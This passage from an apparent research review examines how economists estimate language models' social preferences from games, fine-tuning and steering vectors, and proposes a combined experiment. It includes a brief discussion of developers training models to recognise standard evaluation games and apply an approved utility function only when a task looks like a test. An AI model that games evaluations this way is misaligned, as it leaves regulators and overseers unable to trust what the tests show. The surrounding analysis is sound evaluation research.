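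Abels and colleagues fitted one utility function to three games and to a set of simpler choice tasks. With *n* for an environmental outcome, it can be written as

*U* = *M*[(1 − *a*)*s* + *ao*] − *G*|*s* − *o*| + *Vn*, with *M* + |*G*| + *V* = 1.

*M* is the weight on money, and *a* is the share of that weight on the other player's payoff, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that cares only about the other player. *G* is the weight on the gap between the two payoffs, positive for an agent that dislikes inequality and negative for one that seeks it. *V* is the weight on the environment.

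The model need not choose well. Besides logit noise, four parameters describe ways in which its choices can depart from the best ones:

- A discount factor δ reduces the weight on later rounds.
- With probability ω, the model considers only the current round.
- A repetition term *b* makes it more likely to repeat its last action or, if negative, to switch.
- With probability ε, it lapses and picks at random.

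Each game has 11 possible actions, so the probability of any one of them is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)*p*₁ + ω*p*₂] + ε/11,

where *p*₁ is its probability when the model plans ahead and *p*₂ its probability when it doesn't. Both include the noise and the repetition term.

Without these parameters, a researcher could mistake a short-sighted agent for a selfish one, or an agent that plans ahead for a generous one. Suppose an agent plays a repeated public goods game with a partner who copies its last move, and each token contributed returns 0.7 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player. An agent that contributes 10 tokens loses 3 now but gains 8 in the next round, when the partner also contributes 10. A selfish agent that plans ahead will contribute in every round but the last, while a selfish agent that is short-sighted never will.

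### Three games and fifteen simpler tasks

The first game was a public goods game of this kind. In the second, a collective-risk game, the two players could lose part of what they kept if their combined contributions fell below a threshold. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse if they took too much. Games lasted one to five rounds, and each player received 10 tokens every round. Players' choices also changed an environmental score that never counted towards earnings. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing harmed the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment favoured opposite choices.

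Abels and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for each game, varying the payoffs, the starting gap between the players and the scripted partner's rule. The prompt disclosed this rule. They repeated 100 of the scenarios ten times. The simpler tasks were 15 elicitation tasks with 220 choices, including the 39 dictator games that Bruhin and colleagues had used with people. In some tasks, money could go to a passive recipient. In others, it could go to an environmental cause or towards retiring European emission permits.

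The three open models were Gemma 4 31B from Google, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba. Each played without a persona and with 24 personas that described in ordinary language what to value. One persona cared about nothing in particular, so only 23 had target weights to recover.

### Generous in simple choices, selfish in games

Without a persona, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and the recipient's in the elicitation tasks, but they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff in all three games. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both the tasks and the games.

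In the public goods game above, for example, each token the model contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.3 and raises its partner's by 0.8. In the last round, a selfish agent should contribute nothing, and one that weighs both payoffs equally should contribute everything. The threshold between contributing nothing and everything is an altruism share of about 0.27. The elicitation and game estimates lie on opposite sides of this threshold, so they predict opposite behaviour.

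Abels and colleagues checked whether this difference affected actual choices by using the parameters fitted to the elicitation tasks to predict each model's choices in the final rounds. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money and left their partners with little. Poor long-term planning can't explain the gap, because there is nothing left to plan for in a final round.

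Partners still did fairly well in the other two games, but this doesn't show concern for them. A selfish player may contribute to avoid a shared loss, or take less from a resource because overuse lowers the player's own return.

### Did the method recover the instructed preferences?

The table compares the personas' instructed weights with the average estimates to check whether the method alone could have produced this difference.

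| Instructed weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism share of 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism share of 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality weight of −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality weight of −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality weight of 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money weight of 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money weight of 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money weight of 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

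When the prompt asked for altruism in the games, selfishness in the elicitation tasks, or strong inequality aversion in either, the method detected it. The gap between the two settings and the low inequality weights are therefore unlikely to result from the method failing to detect these preferences.

Moderate weights were harder to recover. In the games, the method could barely distinguish a money weight of one third from one half. Recovery also depended on the setting. Personas that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. In the elicitation tasks, personas with no environmental concern still had an average weight of 0.21. Tasks that offer to fund an environmental cause may suggest that funding it is the right answer.

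If something similar happens with money, sharing may seem appropriate in a dictator game but not in a contribution game. The settings also differed in that the elicitation tasks had a passive recipient, while the games had a partner that followed a fixed rule and may have looked more like a program than a person. Abels and colleagues also used low reasoning effort for the elicitation tasks but do not state what level they used for the games. Since each game had only one description, the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

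### Predicting one game from another

Within each game, the parameters were fitted to three quarters of the scenarios and used to predict choices in the rest. The full model predicted these choices better than a version with preferences fixed at the instructed values, even when that version's noise, planning and lapse parameters were fitted. It also did better than a version that estimated preferences but allowed almost no mistakes.

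They then used all the parameters from one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. The benchmark was an ideal player that had the persona's instructed preferences and almost never made mistakes. The transferred parameters usually predicted the model's exact choice at least as well as the benchmark did. The exceptions were transfers to the shared-resource game for Qwen and from that game to the public goods game for Muse. Parameters from the collective-risk game transferred best, perhaps because it shares features with both other games.

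The transferred parameters had a larger advantage in predicting how likely each choice was, but the ideal player is a weak comparison on this measure. It assigns almost no probability to any choice except the one it ranks highest, so it scores very badly whenever the model chooses something else. Results were mixed for predicting how much each player ended up with, and predictions were consistently worse than the benchmark when parameters from the shared-resource game were used to predict the public goods game.

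These transfer scores are averages over the 23 personas. A model that follows the same instruction in two games will make similar trade-offs in both, so the scores partly measure how consistently it follows instructions. The change between elicitation tasks and games when models had no persona is more relevant to why they share by default.

### Why the inequality estimates disagree

The near-zero inequality weights seem to contradict the estimates by Cook and colleagues, in which most models are much more averse to inequality than people are. Part of the disagreement comes from the formulas.

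Two-player allocations reveal only ρ and σ, the weights on the other player's payoff when the agent is ahead and behind, so they can't determine α, β and altruism separately. Abels and colleagues reduce these to two by assuming that a gap of a given size costs the agent the same whoever is ahead. If *g* is the inequality weight divided by the money weight, then

*a* = (ρ + σ)/2 and *g* = (ρ − σ)/2.

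Choices can now determine both parameters, but only because the formula assumes that any difference between being ahead and being behind reflects altruism. The formula also requires *a* to be between 0 and 1. The average human values of α = 0.47 and β = 0.33 would need an *a* of −0.07, which is just below that range.

A *g* of zero means that the agent gives the other player's payoff the same weight whether the agent is ahead or behind. In the elicitation tasks, *a* was about one half and *g* about zero, the pattern expected of an agent that maximises the players' total payoff. Horton and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek.

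Such an agent is indifferent between divisions of a fixed pot, so even a tiny positive *g* makes an equal split the best choice. Cook and colleagues estimated β = 1.53 and α = 2.09 from Mistral Small 3.1's offers. With the pot set to 1, an agent with *a* = 0.473, *g* = 0.062 and noise of 0.01 would make almost exactly the same offers. Their formula has no altruism term, so it may make a model that mainly values the total look strongly averse to inequality.

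This doesn't reconcile their estimates with the selfish play in the three games. An agent with *a* and *g* both near zero would keep the whole pot. Differences between models may contribute, since the two studies share no models and Cook and colleagues tested older ones. The task must also matter, because the same three models, under the same formula, looked generous in one setting and selfish in the other.

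### Training a model on a utility function

Not every model typically plays selfishly in strategic games. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in prisoner's dilemmas with one player moving first, and in trust and ultimatum games with two choices for each player. They took the payoffs from an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger with 112 people. As the first player in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. As a trustee, it shared the proceeds 95% of the time, compared with 33% for people. These rates barely changed with the payoffs, so GPT-4o may simply have been following a rule to cooperate whenever possible.

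Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated or shared in the same games. But the system prompt told them to decide based on "what you think will maximize your points", so they may have followed instructions better than GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o's behaviour also depended on the prompt. After the other player had defected, it cooperated 2% of the time with the rewritten instructions and 95% of the time with those originally given to people. In one version of the game, cooperating at that point gave GPT-4o 10 points and the defector 90, whereas defecting would have given each player 15, so no inequity-averse agent would have cooperated. The published trust-game prompt also contradicts itself about which of the first player's moves gives the second player a choice, so some of the apparent trust may be confusion.

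Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o, one to be selfish and one to follow the Kantian formula introduced earlier, with a weight of one half. They trained each version on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Every example included step-by-step calculations and the action that maximised the planted utility function. The calculations assumed that other players cooperate as often as people did in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. In four fifths of the examples, altruism or inequity aversion would have led to a different answer.

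The table compares the planted values with the estimates from all three games after training.

| Parameter | People | GPT-4o before training | Selfish version: planted → estimated | Kantian version: planted → estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (behind) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 → −0.03 | 0 → −0.01 |
| β (ahead) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0 → 0.22 | 0 → 0.44 |
| κ (Kantian weight) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.41 |

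In the Kantian version, the estimated Kantian weight, κ, was close to its planted value, but the estimates also showed a strong aversion to being ahead that had not been planted. In the selfish version, κ rose when it should have stayed near zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to identify when a model expects others to act much as it does, because the Kantian and ordinary payoffs are then almost the same.

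The selfish version also didn't always maximise its own expected payoff. In every prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second. In one game, given its stated beliefs about the other player, cooperating first had an expected payoff of 36 points and defecting 56. Defecting was also better under the beliefs used in training, by 32 points to 25. Cooperating first was the correct answer in many training examples, so the model may have learned that answer instead of how to calculate the payoffs.

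In the ultimatum game, the selfish and Kantian versions of GPT-4o also departed from the preferences they were trained to have. Refusing an offer always earned the responder less than accepting it, so a responder with either preference should accept every offer. GPT-4o accepted 92% of unequal offers before training. After training, the selfish version accepted 56% and the Kantian version accepted 49%.

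Training changed behaviour where a simple prompt had not. When told to be purely self-interested, GPT-4o still cooperated every time its partner had cooperated, whereas the trained selfish version never did. This seems to conflict with the success of the personas used by Abels and colleagues, but GPT-4o is an older model and had to answer in at most 20 characters, so it could not work through the payoffs in writing.

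### Behaviour outside the training games

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that might sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy such a car at 20 out of 100 if riding with a family member and 87.5 if riding with a coworker. The Kantian version's ratings were about 66 and 67, but GPT-4o's were already 66 and 71 before training, so training contributed little to the Kantian version's apparent consistency. The selfish version also showed almost no interest in a car that would always protect its passengers, which is hard to reconcile with selfishness.

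The pricing experiment comes closer to how businesses might use these agents. Two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, with three runs in each condition. Selfish sellers who consider only the current round should charge about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.93. The table shows average prices in the last 20 rounds.

| Sellers | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging aggressive pricing |
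|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The utility function planted in the Kantian version predicts high prices, although Lu and colleagues regard that version's low prices as consistent with its training. A Kantian seller gives weight to the profit it would earn if both sellers charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With the study's demand formula and a Kantian weight of one half, two such sellers would each charge about 1.71 in a single round. Low prices would follow if the function also counted the effect on customers, but it contains only the seller's profit. The experiment therefore shows that training changed pricing, but not that the planted preference transferred.

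Fine-tuning also raised the model's score for resisting jailbreak prompts from 0.22 to 0.84. Neither utility function concerns such prompts, so the improvement may come from something else in the training, such as practice at careful reasoning. A comparison model trained on equally detailed calculations without a social preference would help test this.

### What a planted preference can validate

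The most direct way to check an estimator is to test it on choices made by a computer program that follows a known formula with a known amount of noise. If the estimates are wrong, either the method is at fault or the choices don't identify the parameters. With a language model, a researcher knows only what the prompt or training was meant to produce. So the low environmental weight in the shared-resource game could mean that the models didn't follow their instructions or that the estimate is wrong.

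Successful recovery is easier to interpret, because it requires the model to behave roughly as intended and the estimator to detect that behaviour. The altruism results of Abels and colleagues show successful recovery at the extremes. They don't validate small differences between estimates or show what produces a model's choices when it has no persona.

An estimator whose utility function has no term for following rules can't separate a preference from norm compliance. The persona prompt "You care deeply about equality in material outcomes" works as an instruction, and a model that obeys it will choose equal payoffs. The estimated inequality weight will then be near 1. To check for such errors, a researcher could instruct a model to follow a rule regardless of anyone's payoff, such as always contributing half. If the estimate showed altruism, it would be wrong, because the model was only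 obeying the rule. An estimator that included appropriateness ratings might avoid this error.

### Should regulators certify preferences?

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose using such measurements to regulate AI agents. An accredited evaluator would estimate a model's preferences from games, compare them with people's, and test whether the model's preferences predict its behaviour in simulated markets or institutions. If a model passed and its developer disclosed information about its training, the developer would receive some legal protection if the model later caused harm. A stricter system would require insurance, giving insurers a reason to demand independent tests.

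A preference profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games that produced it. Under the proposal, certification would therefore cover a specific combination of model, system prompt, tools and type of work, and changing any of them would require new tests. The difference between elicitation tasks and games supports this restriction. A certificate based on dictator games alone would have described all three models tested by Abels and colleagues as generous.

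The estimates in the proposal show how provisional such a profile can be. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the fine-tuning study and give GPT-4o an α of 0.18, close to the human value of 0.16, but the February 2026 version gives 0.04. The proposal also reports that selfish agents settled at the monopoly price, whereas the later version reports that they charged 1.73.

Developers might also train a model to recognise standard games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues would counter this by varying the payoffs and descriptions, and by looking for fair play that doesn't change with the payoffs. These checks would catch a model that always splits evenly, but they would be less effective against one that applies an approved utility function whenever a task looks like a game, because its choices would respond to payoffs as the evaluator expects. Evaluators would also have to test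 the model in ordinary work, such as settling an invoice, where nothing suggests an experiment.

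## Evidence from inside the model

The tests so far compare a model's choices under different prompts. If a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, researchers can also look for the internal signals behind a choice and alter them while the model answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that shared nearly half of its $100.

### Three ways to find and alter a signal

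Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passes a prompt through 32 layers. Each layer produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations form a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space.

A steering vector is one such direction, and the control vector that Cook and colleagues used is an example. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers average the differences in activations between pairs of contrasting prompts, then add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers.

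A single activation is usually involved in many unrelated concepts, so examining activations one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the prompt. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as the idea of splitting equally.

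Activation patching tests whether a feature affects the model's answer. Researchers record the feature's strength under one prompt, then set it to that value while the model processes a second prompt. If this moves the answer towards the one given under the first prompt, the feature affects the answer.

### Features behind the dictator's gift

Zhang and colleagues began with two prompts that differ in a single word. The "generous" prompt had produced an average gift of 49.1%, and the "selfish" prompt had produced 22.1%. They took the activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the selfish from the generous, and scored each feature by how far the difference pointed in that feature's direction.

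They repeated this with eight variations that changed the endowment, the wording of the task or the persona words. Within each layer, they shortlisted up to 1,000 features for each pair of prompts and kept only those that appeared on all nine shortlists with the same sign. The 2,048 highest-ranked of these, about 0.024% of all features, were most common around layer 20.

Next they sorted the candidate features by the kinds of question that activated them. They labelled 327 features System 1 because these were relatively more active on tasks such as judging sentiment or stereotypes, and 328 System 2 because they were more active on multi-step reasoning. The labels describe activity on six benchmarks and do not imply that the model thinks as people do.

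Patching all 2,048 features moved gifts strongly towards those made under the opposite prompt, and patching only the 655 labelled features had nearly the same effect. Most of the effect came from the reasoning features. When Zhang and colleagues set these to their "selfish" values under the generous prompt, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and with a random set of unlabelled features by 0.6 points.

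They then combined the 655 features into a steering vector and applied it to a prompt with no persona. Adding the vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector also worked in games that were not used to build it. As a trustor, the model normally sent 16.4% of its endowment, but 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Adding the vector also raised contributions to a public good, offers in the ultimatum game, and the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder.

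As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three short puzzles with numerical answers, such as the price of a ball when a bat costs $10 more. The answers hardly changed.

### A more generous choice or a larger number?

The vector may encode concern for the recipient, knowledge of what generosity requires, or just which number to write. The transfer to other games weakens the last possibility, since the public goods game had a $20 endowment and so a different range of answers. But it doesn't rule it out, because every game asked for a whole number and the generous or fair answer was always the larger one. The puzzles are a weak control because each has one correct answer, and steering might change an open choice without changing the answers to the puzzles. A better test would be to ask the model how much it would keep, because the generous answer would then be the smaller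 number.

The way the features were labeled is another reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues labeled each feature by the ten output tokens it most directly promotes. They counted a feature as fairness-related if those tokens included a word such as "equal" or a number such as "50", and as self-interested if they included "zero" or "0". Patching both groups at once changed gifts substantially, while patching features that promote emotional words had little effect. Some of the influential features may therefore select the answer at the end of the calculation.

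Steering vectors can capture an answer's letter more than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built vectors from judgements about social norms, with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. In all five reassignments, the vectors steered the models more towards the original letter than towards the original meaning. On a different set of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter, so the problem depends on the task.

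Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived a vector by comparing altruistic with non-altruistic responses from Qwen 2.5-7B to 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. Adding this vector raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Because the vector came from these dilemmas, it is unlikely to encode a particular sum to give.

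Subtracting that vector worked less well. Subtracting a moderate amount made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more increased its offers. Steering also affected the model's language more than its choices. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, strong steering tripled the altruism rating that another model gave the responses, but raised the amount paid by only half.

The pattern across games is also hard to explain with a single weight on payoffs. If Zhang and colleagues' vector made the model value the other player's payoff more, the model should have accepted smaller ultimatum offers, because a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. Instead, the smallest offer it would accept rose. Stronger inequity aversion could explain that increase, but it fits the trust game poorly. A trustor who expects nothing back and wants equal payoffs should send 25%, which leaves both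 players with $75. The model sent 43.2%, which left it with $56.80 and the other player with $129.60, so it must have expected a substantial return or had some other reason to send so much. A fairness norm that draws answers towards 50% would fit both results.

### Steering by gender, framing and future meetings

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, looked for the effects of particular circumstances inside the same Llama model. The model played dictators of different ages and genders. Some could only give money while others could also take it, and some would meet the recipient afterwards. The model correctly calculated both players' final amounts in 571 of 1,000 trials, and in those it gave either nothing (35%) or half (65%).

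The odds of giving were 2.9 times as high when taking was impossible, and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet later. A fixed weight on the recipient's payoff explains neither difference. The effect of making taking impossible resembles the human results on taking. The effect of a later meeting suggests concern for reputation, although expecting to meet may also make the recipient seem less like a stranger.

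Ma then built a vector for the change from a male to a female persona and removed what it shared with the other variables. Ma kept only the part of the vector that pointed along the difference between giving half and giving nothing, and injected that part at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers. Stronger injections should have made the female persona increase giving more, but injection strength was almost uncorrelated with the persona's effect. That effect was statistically significant in 320 of the 1,891 combinations of strength and layer, and positive in 315 of those, including many where the injection should have reduced it.

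Ma's results look much like what chance would produce if the injections did nothing. If the true effect equalled Ma's estimate before steering, about a fifth of samples this size would show a significant effect, nearly always a positive one. The experiment shows that circumstances affect Llama's giving, but it provides little evidence that this vector controls it or that, as Ma suggests, researchers could pick whichever combination produces the effect they want.

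### Concern for others or playing a generous part?

A vector built from the word "generous" may, like the control vector of Cook and colleagues, simply work as an instruction to act like a certain kind of person. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, found that steering often changed a larger Llama model's behaviour more than a simple persona prompt did. This advantage shrank when the prompts included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

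Most of the difference between the two persona prompts comes from the word "selfish". Llama gave 46.4% with no persona, so that word accounts for 24.3 of the 27 points. Subtracting the vector may only reproduce the effect of telling the model to be selfish, which wouldn't explain why it shares without a persona. To test whether the features cause that default sharing, researchers would have to switch them off under the neutral prompt and see whether Llama gives less.

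*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so even if steering were more successful, it would not establish which concept a vector represents. The same problem arises when several utility functions fit the same choices.

Prompts in which the appropriate act differs from the beneficial one would help distinguish the readings. In one, custom requires players to hand over half their tokens, but the tokens expire before the recipient can use them. In another, custom requires players to keep their tokens, even though the recipient would get four for each one given. The table shows what adding the vector should do under each reading.

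| Situation | Concern for the recipient | Knowledge of the appropriate act | Larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom favours giving; the recipient gains nothing | No change | Gives more | Gives more |
| Custom favours keeping; the recipient gains four per token | Gives more | No change, or gives less | Gives more |
| Ordinary game, but the model states how much it keeps | Keeps less | Keeps less | Keeps more |

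As in tests based on choices alone, people would first have to rate how appropriate each act is. The contrast can then separate benefit to recipients from appropriateness. It still cannot distinguish concern for recipients from a good imitation of it, because a model imitating someone who cares about them would also respond to their gains.

### Has anyone run the contrast?

No published study appears to have run this test on an allocation game. In the closest study, *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether various acts were acceptable. Some questions cited a social rule, while others asked about the effects on the people involved. Shi found one direction for the type of question and a separate one for whether the act was acceptable.

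Ten of Shi's scenarios had opposite correct answers depending on the type of question. Steering a Qwen model along the first direction raised its score on the rule questions from four out of ten to seven and left its score on the other questions at eight. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and the direction may track wording more than moral reasoning. On newly written questions, a simple keyword detector identified the type 75% of the time, while a classifier that used the activations did so 59% of the time. The models were also judging other people's acts and had no payoff of their own at stake.

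In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared scenarios about moral matters such as care and fairness with scenarios in which someone only broke a social convention. The two kinds were separable in all seven base models they tested, so the distinction arises in pretraining. Steering along the moral directions changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, but the study did not have the models divide money.

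Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was one of the 14 models studied, so researchers could check whether its generous–selfish vector lies closer to the direction for care or the direction for convention. A close match with care would suggest that the vector affects choices through care, though it could still affect them through something else.

Research on models' regard for one another has so far measured only behaviour. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 met the criteria for such regard 38% of the time, and other models did so 27% to 32% of the time. Claude helped more when the other model expressed greater distress and when helping required less of it, as we would expect if it were acting out of concern. But its helping also varied with the recipient's label and the user's description of the research.

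The contrast may be difficult to run because steering can fail when motives conflict. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that researchers could read signals of empathy from a model's activations, but altering those activations gave them at most partial control over its answers. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) found that steering was less effective when helping a distressed user conflicted with the model's assigned task. If adding the vector had no effect where custom favours keeping, the vector might encode appropriateness, or the conflict might have blocked the steering. Researchers could test whether steering can change the choice in that situation at all by adding a second vector, built from an explicit instruction to benefit the recipient whatever the custom.

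## A combined experiment that could separate the motives

No published experiment combines all the controls needed to separate the six explanations. The design below is original and draws on the studies already discussed. Nobody has run it, and the numbers in its worked example are invented.

### One function for all the motives

An agent takes an action *a* that leaves it with *s* units. Its utility is

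*U*(*a*) = *s* − α*D* − β*A* + *eT* + *rKo* + *vqI*(*a*) + γ*N*(*a*).

- *D* is the average amount by which the other players are ahead of the agent, and *A* is the average amount by which the agent is ahead of them. Their weights, α and β, are Fehr and Schmidt's.
- *T* is everyone's combined payoff, and *e* is the concern for efficiency.
- *K* is 1 after a kind act that another player chose, −1 after an unkind one, and 0 if nobody chose it. That player's payoff is *o*, and *r* is the weight on reciprocity.
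- *q* is the probability that someone sees the choice, *I*(*a*) is what observers would think of it, and *v* is the concern for reputation.
- *N*(*a*) is the appropriateness rating, and γ is the weight on norms.

The weight of 1 on *s* sets the scale. Simple altruism doesn't need a separate term, because an agent with efficiency weight *e* makes the same choices as an altruist with *w* = *e*/(1 + *e*).

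The probability of choosing *a* is

*P*(*a*) = (1 − ψ)·exp(*U*(*a*)/τ)/Σexp(*U*(*b*)/τ) + ψ*C*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all available actions *b* and τ is the noise. With probability ψ the agent ignores its utility and answers by script. *C*(*a*) is 1 for the customary answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers must write down the customary answer before collecting data, because a dictator game has two candidates: the textbook answer of giving nothing and the popular answer of giving half.

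The function leaves out warm glow, Kantian morality and special concern for the poorest player. Researchers could fit each of these as a rival model.

### The treatments

In the baseline, the agent has 10 units and an anonymous recipient has none. The agent can keep everything or hand over 5. The prompt promises privacy, and the recipient has done nothing beforehand. Seven treatments change this situation:

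- Price of giving: each unit handed over becomes 0.25, 1 or 4 units for the recipient.
- Third recipient: the agent gets 5 units whatever it does, and decides whether two other players get 5 each or 4 and 9.
- Earlier move: the recipient adds 2 units to the agent's 8, or destroys 2 of the agent's 12. In a control version, a computer does this at random.
- Observation: the prompt names an observer who will see the choice and who admires either generosity or thrift.
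- New labels: the payoffs stay the same, but the prompt describes sharing as "giving" in one version and as "overriding the assigned amounts" in another.
- Unfamiliar story: the same payoffs appear in a setting unlike any published experiment, such as two repair depots dividing spare filters.
- Reversed payoffs: the prompt still looks like a dictator game, but the recipient also starts with 10 units and loses one for each unit the agent hands over.

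The table shows what an agent with only one motive would do.

| Treatment | Identifies | Inequity aversion | Efficiency concern | Reciprocity | Reputation concern | Norm compliance | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of giving | Weights on the recipient's payoff when ahead and behind | Shares less at 0.25 than at 1 | Shares only at 4 | Keeps | Keeps in private | Follows the ratings | Shares |
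| Third recipient | *e*, separately from α and β | 5 and 5 | 4 and 9 | Indifferent | Indifferent in private | Follows the ratings | 5 and 5 |
| Earlier move | *r* | No change | No change | Shares more after a chosen kind act | Keeps in private | Follows the ratings | Shares |
| Observation | *v* | No change | No change | No change | Does what the observer admires | Follows the ratings | Shares |
| New labels | γ | No change | No change | No change | Keeps in private | Changes with the ratings | Shares if the game is recognisable |
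| Unfamiliar story | ψ, when combined with new labels | No change | No change | No change | Keeps in private | Follows the ratings | No customary answer |
| Reversed payoffs | ψ | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps in private | Follows the ratings | Shares |

The first two treatments are informative only together, because two-player choices cannot separate efficiency from inequity aversion. For the observation treatment, the experimenter should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to estimate the probability that someone will read its answer, since *v* multiplies *q*.

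### Measuring what counts as appropriate

A norm-follower can produce the pattern in any other column of the table if the ratings happen to match it. Each version of each treatment therefore needs its own ratings, from people who see the exact prompt and know both that an AI is choosing and whose units it is dividing. Collecting these ratings is expensive. Niszczota and Antoniou recruited 580 people per condition for the dictator study in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* so that they could reliably detect small differences. Ten conditions of that size would need 5,800 raters.

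Using fewer raters increases the random error in *N*, which makes γ look smaller than it is. Because ratings usually rise and fall with payoffs, the payoff terms then absorb part of the norm's effect, and a norm-following model can look as if it cares about others.

Experimenters also have to decide whose norm to measure. In *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022), raters tried to match the answers of a named group, either people at their university or people born in a particular country. For an AI agent, the group might be the general public, the agent's users or the staff of the company that runs it.

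New labels help only if they change the ratings enough to change agents' choices. Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008) compared giving with taking. On a scale from −1 to 1, raters scored a 9–1 division 1.61 below an even split when the dictator gave $1, and 1.80 below when the dictator took $4. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, only agents with a norm weight γ between about 2.2 and 2.5 would switch from one division to the other.

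Using another of their descriptions would detect many more norm-followers. Raters scored keeping all $10 in the ordinary game 1.76 below an even split, but scored leaving quietly with the $10, so that the recipient never heard of the game, only 0.82 below. Agents with γ between about 2.8 and 6.1 would share in the ordinary game but take the exit. But the exit also hides the choice from the recipient, so an experimenter who uses it must check that reputation doesn't explain the switch.

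### Can the model rate its own options?

Asking the model for ratings is much cheaper, and models seem to know a great deal about norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models' ratings of 37 everyday behaviours in 15 situations with those of 555 Americans, and found that the models predicted the average rating better than individual people did. But everyday behaviour differs from dividing money on someone's behalf, and the test needs more than accuracy about people's views.

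The model's choices may bias its ratings, which is the larger problem. If it has just shared, it may rate sharing as appropriate because that is consistent with its choice. Collecting the ratings in a fresh conversation removes that influence, but the same training still shapes both answers. That training may make "share" a likely choice and "sharing is appropriate" a likely rating without either causing the other. The estimate of γ would then be too high, and a pure norm model would seem to explain all the choices.

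This worry appears to be minor for people. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings of dictator giving from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found that the ratings were stable across roles. Nobody has shown this for language models.

Human ratings should therefore be the main measure. Where the model's ratings differ from people's, the experimenter can test which set better predicts the model's choices. If the model's own ratings predict them better, it may be following a standard it learned from its developer, or the ratings may be contaminated. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes a related comparison between the objectives models report and those estimated from their choices.

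### Two agents that look alike at baseline

One hypothetical agent is inequity-averse, with β = 0.7 and α = 0.3, and has no other motive. A second agent follows norms, with γ = 4, and puts no weight on anyone else's payoff. It also answers by script in one choice out of five (ψ = 0.2). Both have noise of τ = 0.5.

At baseline, keeping everything gives the inequity-averse agent a utility of 10 − 7 = 3, and sharing gives it 5. The norm-follower gives up 5 units by sharing, but sharing is rated 1.75 higher, which adds 7 to the agent's utility. Sharing therefore raises each agent's utility by 2, and both almost always share.

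The table shows how often each agent shares or, in the third-recipient treatment, how often it chooses 5 and 5. The second column gives the invented rating of that option minus the rating of the alternative.

| Situation | Rating difference | Inequity-averse agent | Norm-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.75 | 98% | 99% |
| Each unit given becomes 0.25 | 1.50 | 22% | 90% |
| Third recipient | 0.25 | 87% | 90% |
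| Recipient destroyed 2 units | 1.25 | 98% | 60% |
| Computer destroyed 2 units | 1.75 | 98% | 99% |
| Observer who admires generosity | 1.75 | 98% | 99% |
| New labels | 0.75 | 98% | 21% |
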